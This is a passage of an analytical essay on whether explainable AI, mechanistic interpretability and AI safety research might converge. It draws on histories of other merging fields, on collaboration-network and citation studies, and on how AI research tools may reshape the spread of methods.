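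| | Network science | Cognitive science | Neuroscience | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who entered | Physicists and mathematicians | Founders from AI and psychology, who invited four other disciplines | No single group of outsiders | MI researchers, many of them new to NLP |
| Who had prior claims | Social scientists | All six disciplines | Molecular biology, neurology, psychology | XAI and NLP interpretability |
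| Shared object | Networks | The mind | The nervous system | Trained neural networks |
| Shared tools | Graph theory, centrality | Computational models | Not measured | Gradients, probes, interventions |
| Shared venues | Few, apart from a special issue | A journal and a society | Its own journals | Large conferences and some workshops |
| Shared training and funding | Not measured | Training uneven, funding not measured | Not measured | Close between MI and AI safety, limited with XAI |
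| Time taken | About 7 years to one-way citation | No merger after 40 years | About 50 years | About 3 years until many NLP researchers used the MI label |

The network science case most closely resembles the relationship between MI and NLP interpretability. In both, newcomers took up a subject that others had studied for years, the older group complained of reinvention, and within a decade some of that group were building on the newcomers' work. The revival of Milgram's work also has a parallel, since Barez and colleagues included older work in their history of MI, but one survey is much weaker evidence than a change in what a whole literature cites.

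The two groups of newcomers, however, were organised differently. If the reader of Hargittai's post was right, the physicists hardly read one another's work, whereas MI researchers had common forums, mentors and funders almost from the start. The physicists could also return to an established discipline with its own jobs and journals. Many MI researchers had no such discipline to return to, which may have given them more reason to seek acceptance at academic conferences.

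The comparison fits MI and XAI less well. Scott accused physicists of not looking for earlier work, but Olah knew the work on saliency maps and chose a new name to set circuits research apart from it. Because that separation was deliberate, better literature searches would do little to reduce it.

Lazer and colleagues' special issue does suggest a precaution for measuring that gap. Five articles produced three quarters of the contact they found. Workshops that invite both XAI and MI speakers could also concentrate contact in a few papers, so an analyst should count citations in ordinary conference papers separately.

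Cognitive science is a better guide to how XAI and MI might share a venue. Bender estimates that psychology has ten to a hundred times as many potential contributors as anthropology, so even a journal with impartial editors would publish far more psychology. XAI's literature is likewise much larger than MI's, so a journal open to all of interpretability might publish mostly XAI. Machine-learning conferences can have the opposite imbalance, and at ICLR 2025 MI papers outnumbered those on feature attribution. Which group dominates a shared venue would depend heavily on who runs it and what its reviewers expect. Reviewers who wanted a user study from every paper would drive away MI authors, much as Gentner says demands for human experiments exclude people who build simulations.

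Interpretability has no counterpart to the Sloan report or to the society that followed it. XAI, MI and AI safety researchers never agreed to form one field, so a lack of unity would not mean they had failed at something they attempted. Gentner partly blames AI's retreat on companies whose projects don't require anyone to think about cognition, whereas AI companies do employ people to study the insides of models. That could change if more of them decide, as Google DeepMind's team did with Gemini, that reading a model's written reasoning is enough for the problem at hand.

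The way AI became a separate specialty shows what MI would need to do the same. AI had journals with a common pattern of citation, and later departments and courses. MI has training programmes and a regular workshop, but the workshop publishes no proceedings, and most MI papers still appear at general conferences.

Neuroscience is the most encouraging comparison for anyone who hopes for a merger, but only part of psychology joined it, which suggests that a merger might be selective. A field formed around the internals of neural networks could likewise include MI, NLP interpretability and the XAI researchers who score internal components, but leave out those who design counterfactual explanations for loan applicants. Neurology, like AI safety, has practical aims. In 2001 this medical specialty was firmly separate, with 75 of its 80 journals significantly assigned, yet within four years it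 was part of neuroscience on the map. A practical mission evidently does not prevent a field from joining a scientific one, although treating brain disease requires knowledge of the brain more obviously than making AI safe requires MI.

The fifty years that neuroscience took don't predict how long these fields would take to join. AI researchers publish preprints within days and change topics quickly, while the neuroscience map depends on journals, which change slowly. The same kind of map would not work for interpretability, because it would show NeurIPS and ICML as single points, although each publishes XAI, MI and a great deal of unrelated research.

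An analyst could instead cluster individual papers, as Cunningham and Greene did for XAI, and add Rosvall and Bergstrom's significance test. The analyst would then look for the sign seen in 2003. If NLP interpretability papers still clustered with the rest of NLP, but in far fewer than 95% of the altered copies, their old ties would already be weakening.

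## What studies of merging fields predict for interpretability

Other researchers have looked for rules that apply to many fields, by simulating scientists, comparing networks of co-authors or asking how intellectual movements win support. None of them wrote about interpretability, so any predictions for XAI, MI and AI safety have to be inferred from their work. Such predictions are worth making only if later evidence could count against them.

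### Fields as groups of collaborators

Sun, Kaur and colleagues (2012), in *Social Dynamics of Science*, simulated a science with no discoveries in it. Fields in their model appear, divide and combine only because of who writes papers with whom. The simulation starts with one author, one paper and one field, and then adds a paper at every step:

1. The program picks a first author at random. With a fixed probability it creates a newcomer instead, and gives the newcomer a randomly chosen first co-author.
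2. It finds more co-authors by a random walk. At each author the walk either stops or moves on to one of that author's past collaborators, favouring frequent ones.
3. The paper takes on all its authors' fields. The field that most of them share becomes its main topic, and every author joins that field.
4. Now and then, the program picks a field and checks whether to split it, or picks two fields with an author in common and checks whether to merge them.

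The check in the last step uses modularity, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected if authors had as many links as before but random partners. For a network that contains only two groups, the condition for merging them simplifies to

x > 2a(1 − a)

Here x is the share of links that cross between the groups, and a is the first group's share of all link ends. The right-hand side is the crossing share expected by chance, so two groups merge only if they collaborate with each other more than chance predicts. For groups of equal size, over half the links must cross. This standard is much stricter than Rosvall and Bergstrom's, whose method merged two equal fields in the earlier example when slightly more than a fifth of the steps crossed.

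If XAI had 90% of the link ends and MI had 10%, more than 18% of all links would have to cross between the fields for them to merge. That would require MI researchers to find more than 90% of their co-authors in XAI, so the model predicts that the two will stay separate. For AI safety and AI ethics, Roytburg and Miller's figures imply that about 17% of links cross between the fields, while a merger would require nearly 50%.

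The model is much more likely to count MI and AI safety as one community, because so many people work in both. But it also splits fields easily, since it can divide a field wherever two groups have fewer links between them than expected by chance. If pragmatic and ambitious MI researchers stopped writing papers together, the model would soon count them as two fields.

How far to trust these predictions depends on how well the model matches real science. Sun and colleagues found no dataset that connected authors, papers and fields, so they used three datasets that each covered one pair:

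| Average | Real data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Papers per author | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Authors per field | 45 | 60 |
| Fields per author | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Papers per field | 24 | 22 |
| Fields per paper | 3.6 | 3.3 |

These matches are limited evidence for the model because Sun and colleagues tuned it separately to each dataset, setting the chance that a new paper brings in a new author at 90% for one and 4% for another. The model also reproduced the shapes of the distributions, including a few fields with a great many authors. This is better evidence, because no single rule had built those shapes in. The model's worst error is that it puts authors in too many fields, because one paper is enough to join a field. But an XAI researcher who helps with one MI paper does not usually become an MI researcher.

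Although Sun and colleagues did not try to forecast any particular merger, their main assumption, that collaboration drives changes in fields, implies that people should write papers with a community before they take up its label. Many NLP researchers began to call their work mechanistic while the original MI community still had a separate social network. If few of them had first written papers with that community, that would count against Sun and colleagues' model.

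*Knowledge Evolution in Physics Research*, a 2017 study, comes closer to a real forecast. It measured how strongly groups of physics papers were connected in one year and how much they mixed in the next. For the 1990s, the rank correlation was 0.804, so the most strongly connected pairs tended to mix most. The ordinary correlation was only 0.504, which means the method is better at ranking pairs than at predicting how much they will mix. An analyst could similarly rank pairs of interpretability areas by their shared references and see whether pairs that join XAI with MI rise in the ranking.

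More joint papers between XAI and MI would not be enough on their own to show that the fields are converging. *Community Structure and the Evolution of Interdisciplinarity in Slovenia's Scientific Collaboration Network* (Lužar, Levnajić and colleagues, 2014) found that interdisciplinary research in Slovenia had grown only in proportion to the whole network over about twenty years.

### When separate groups join up

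A young field often consists of small teams that have never written a paper with each other. In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009) followed eight fields from their beginnings and found that such teams tend to join into a giant component, a connected network that contains most of the field's authors. The exception was cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place near room temperature, which attracted 1,637 authors but never formed a giant component.

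In their report on the same project, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, describe the growth of each network with the formula

links = A × (authors)^α

If α is above 1, the average author gains links as the field grows. Research on cosmological inflation had an α of 1.38, so each doubling of its authors raised the number of links per author by 30%. H5N1 influenza research had an α of 1.05, which gives a rise of about 4% per doubling. Cold fusion had an α of 0.99, which means no gain.

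Bettencourt and Kaiser attribute the differences to shared concepts and techniques. Quantum computing became denser only after researchers had a common framework in the mid-1990s. Cold fusion researchers shared a goal but no working method, and influenza researchers came together mainly because of public concern about a pandemic. If this explanation is right, MI should become denser faster than AI safety as a whole, because MI researchers share techniques while safety researchers mostly share a goal. XAI and MI should merge if their shared mathematics leads researchers to work together. The explanation would be weakened if both groups kept using gradients and probes for years but the links between them grew no faster than their membership.

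The contrast between goals and techniques may not hold up, though. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) used a much larger set of influenza papers and found that H5N1 research had formed a giant component when it had only 18 authors. Sustainability science, another field with a practical goal, needed 6,285. That leaves cold fusion as the only clear failure. The range is also too wide to predict how many authors interpretability would need.

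*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) provides a larger test. Citron and Way used software to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics. In 22 topics, scattered teams first joined into a loose, treelike network and then became densely connected. Another 17 stopped at the treelike stage, and nine hardly joined up at all. Missing data explains some of the topics that didn't become dense. Several experimental topics did become dense when Citron and Way repeated the analysis with a database that covered them better. A dataset without forum posts could make MI look fragmented for the same reason.

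Even a dense network can depend on old links. When Citron and Way deleted links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, some giant components formed much later, and one began to fragment. Old links matter for interpretability because a single large paper can connect many people who never work together again. For example, the 27-author survey by Barez and colleagues adds 351 links.

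A giant component in the co-authorship network would also be weak evidence that XAI and MI had become one field. In a 2008 report, Bettencourt and Kaiser call a giant component probably necessary for a unified field but not sufficient, since authors across an entire preprint server can form one. XAI and MI authors are probably already connected through well-known machine-learning researchers. A better test is whether the chains of co-authors between them become shorter when only recent links are counted. These chains should already be short between MI and safety researchers. If they grew longer while the two groups shared more techniques, that would count against the account.

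### Movements, money and recruits

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compare intellectual change to a social movement. They study organised groups that pursue, for a limited time, a research programme at odds with what their field expects. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four propositions. Such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status people object to the main tendencies in their field. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs and prestige, and if its members have places to spend time with possible recruits. Its success also depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that appeal to the concerns of people already in the field.

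MI's history fits all four propositions, with Olah's objections to saliency maps and the recruits who came through MATS as examples. But the propositions are broad enough to also fit XAI, which had DARPA's money and regulators' interest, so the theory needs a harder test than whether it fits a field's past.

Frickel and Gross's theory makes different predictions for XAI and MI than for MI and AI safety. It predicts that XAI researchers will take up MI where the label helps them get grants, students or jobs, which would be closer to absorption than merger. The theory would look wrong if they widely adopted MI without these advantages, or ignored it for years despite them. It also predicts that MI will stay close to AI safety while safety funders and company laboratories pay for it, and will drift towards other audiences if they stop. If MI researchers lost most of that support and still organised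 their work around safety several years later, resources would matter less than Frickel and Gross suppose.

The first proposition is also relevant to the dispute within MI. Nanda, a high-status researcher, has publicly rejected the field's original aim, and Google DeepMind has money and jobs to offer, so the conditions for a separate pragmatic movement exist. A separate workshop and training programme would be signs that such a movement had formed, but so far the two sides meet at the same MI workshop.

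In the interview with Muehlhauser, who then ran the AI safety organisation MIRI, Frickel called the theory "still under development" and said that case studies reveal little about the wider conditions that produce movements. Other scholars had mostly added to the theory without challenging it. Nobody seems to have counted the movements that failed despite having money, recruits and prestige, so the theory is a better guide to what MI needs than to how likely it is to succeed.

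### Whether researchers gain by joining subfields

Researchers might also bring XAI and MI together because it helps their careers. Leahey and Moody (2014), in *Sociological innovation through subfield integration*, found that sociology articles combining subfields received more citations, particularly if the combination was rare. They found little disadvantage for the authors. A seminar abstract on what appears to be the same research, *Conceptual metaphors and empirical leaps* (University of Washington CSSS), adds that such papers were no less likely to appear in prestigious journals, except for the *American Sociological Review*.

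A later study by Leahey and other colleagues examined 900 scientists from many fields and their roughly 30,000 articles. Interdisciplinary researchers were cited more but published less, especially when their fields were far apart. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Leahey attributes the lower output to the difficulty of learning new material and communicating with collaborators. People who had worked together before had less difficulty, and peer review did not seem to be the obstacle. Researchers who wrote separate papers in different fields published more than others, so the slowdown came from combining fields within a paper.

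The kind of combination matters too. Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, found that papers gained citations by drawing on more fields, but lost them by dividing their references evenly among fields or by drawing on very different ones. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* is more favourable to distant combinations. In citation studies, the effect of a combination is also hard to separate from the effect of the researchers' reputations.

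These results suggest that MI researchers will borrow particular XAI techniques more often than they will write papers that draw equally on both fields. RelP, for example, uses an XAI rule inside an MI method. A paper that joins XAI and MI should receive more citations than similar papers from the same year and venue. If it doesn't, Leahey and Moody's finding does not apply here. MI and safety already appear together so often that combining them should bring few extra citations. If rare combinations earn more citations, the incentive to join XAI with MI should also weaken as more people do it, so that incentive is unlikely to produce a full merger.

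### Faster research and fewer decision-makers

Interpretability differs from the fields in these studies. Bettencourt and Kaiser mostly followed fields over decades, and suggest that postdoctoral researchers, who move to a new institution every few years, knit those fields together. In MI and AI safety, fellowships and company hiring probably play a similar role, but faster. They do less to connect XAI with MI, because few of these programmes are aimed at XAI researchers.

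A few companies and funders also have far more influence on interpretability than any one university department had on string theory. The random choices in Sun and colleagues' model largely average out over thousands of authors, but they don't if one laboratory can move an experienced team to new problems, as Google DeepMind did. Because of this difference, most predictions about timing don't carry over to interpretability, though predictions about direction may.

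Forums are less of a problem for the theories than for the data, because Bettencourt and Kaiser expected informal exchanges, if anyone could measure them, to show much the same pattern as co-authorship. An analyst would still have to include forum posts in the data, along with the unlabelled papers that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka described.

### When AI systems read and run the research

The more serious difficulty is that in Sun and colleagues' model, knowledge of a field spreads only when people write papers together. Researchers now use AI to search the literature and carry out experiments, so knowledge can also spread between people who have never met.

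Mechanist, the research system built by Wang and colleagues, rewrites a user's question in the terminology of each relevant field and searches by meaning as well as by keyword. It can therefore find studies that use different words for the same idea, which MI and NLP researchers often failed to do. Besides its graph of work on AI mechanisms, it can search 43 million papers from 26 disciplines. It then chooses from a library of 32 methods that includes tools from both XAI and MI, so a user could combine SHAP with activation patching without knowing which community developed either.

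Such tools could also make research more uniform. Wang and colleagues had several systems reproduce 16 published papers. One experiment required steering a model with recursive feature machines, a specialised method. Mechanist used it, but the general-purpose agent Claude Code substituted a better-known steering method. If many researchers relied on agents that chose familiar techniques over specialised ones, XAI and MI might converge in method simply because both used fewer methods.

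Evidence from other sciences is mixed. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers who adopted language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and that the works they cited were slightly newer and less cited than those in other papers. That would help authors find neglected XAI or NLP work. But in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers and found that AI use narrowed research. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, AI use reduced the range of topics by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%.

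The two studies measure different things. Hao and colleagues' papers go back to 1980, long before chatbots, and Physics World lists their disciplines as physics, biology, chemistry, geology, materials science and medicine, not computer science. The effect may also depend on the tool. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shifted basic research towards less-studied proteins. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on other proteins.

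### How much confidence the predictions deserve

The safest prediction is that XAI and MI will not merge through co-authorship in the next few years, because they differ in size and recruit separately. AI tools do little to weaken this prediction, since using the same software gives two people no particular reason to write a paper together. MI's closeness to AI safety also seems likely to depend on funding and jobs, because MI has few funders and so relies more on each one. This second prediction deserves less confidence because it gives no date and comes from a theory that researchers have illustrated more than tested.

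The predictions about citation rewards are weaker. A reward that takes years to arrive may not influence researchers who expect the field to look different by then, and taking time to learn another literature is a bigger disadvantage when rivals publish within weeks. AI could shorten that time, in which case evenly balanced hybrids might become more common than the older studies suggest.

Historical studies help least in predicting how methods will spread. If AI agents choose techniques from a common library, XAI and MI could come to use the same methods within a year or two while their authors, citations and goals hardly change. Co-authorship would also become a poorer measure of how knowledge moves between communities, because a list of human authors doesn't show whose work an agent drew on.
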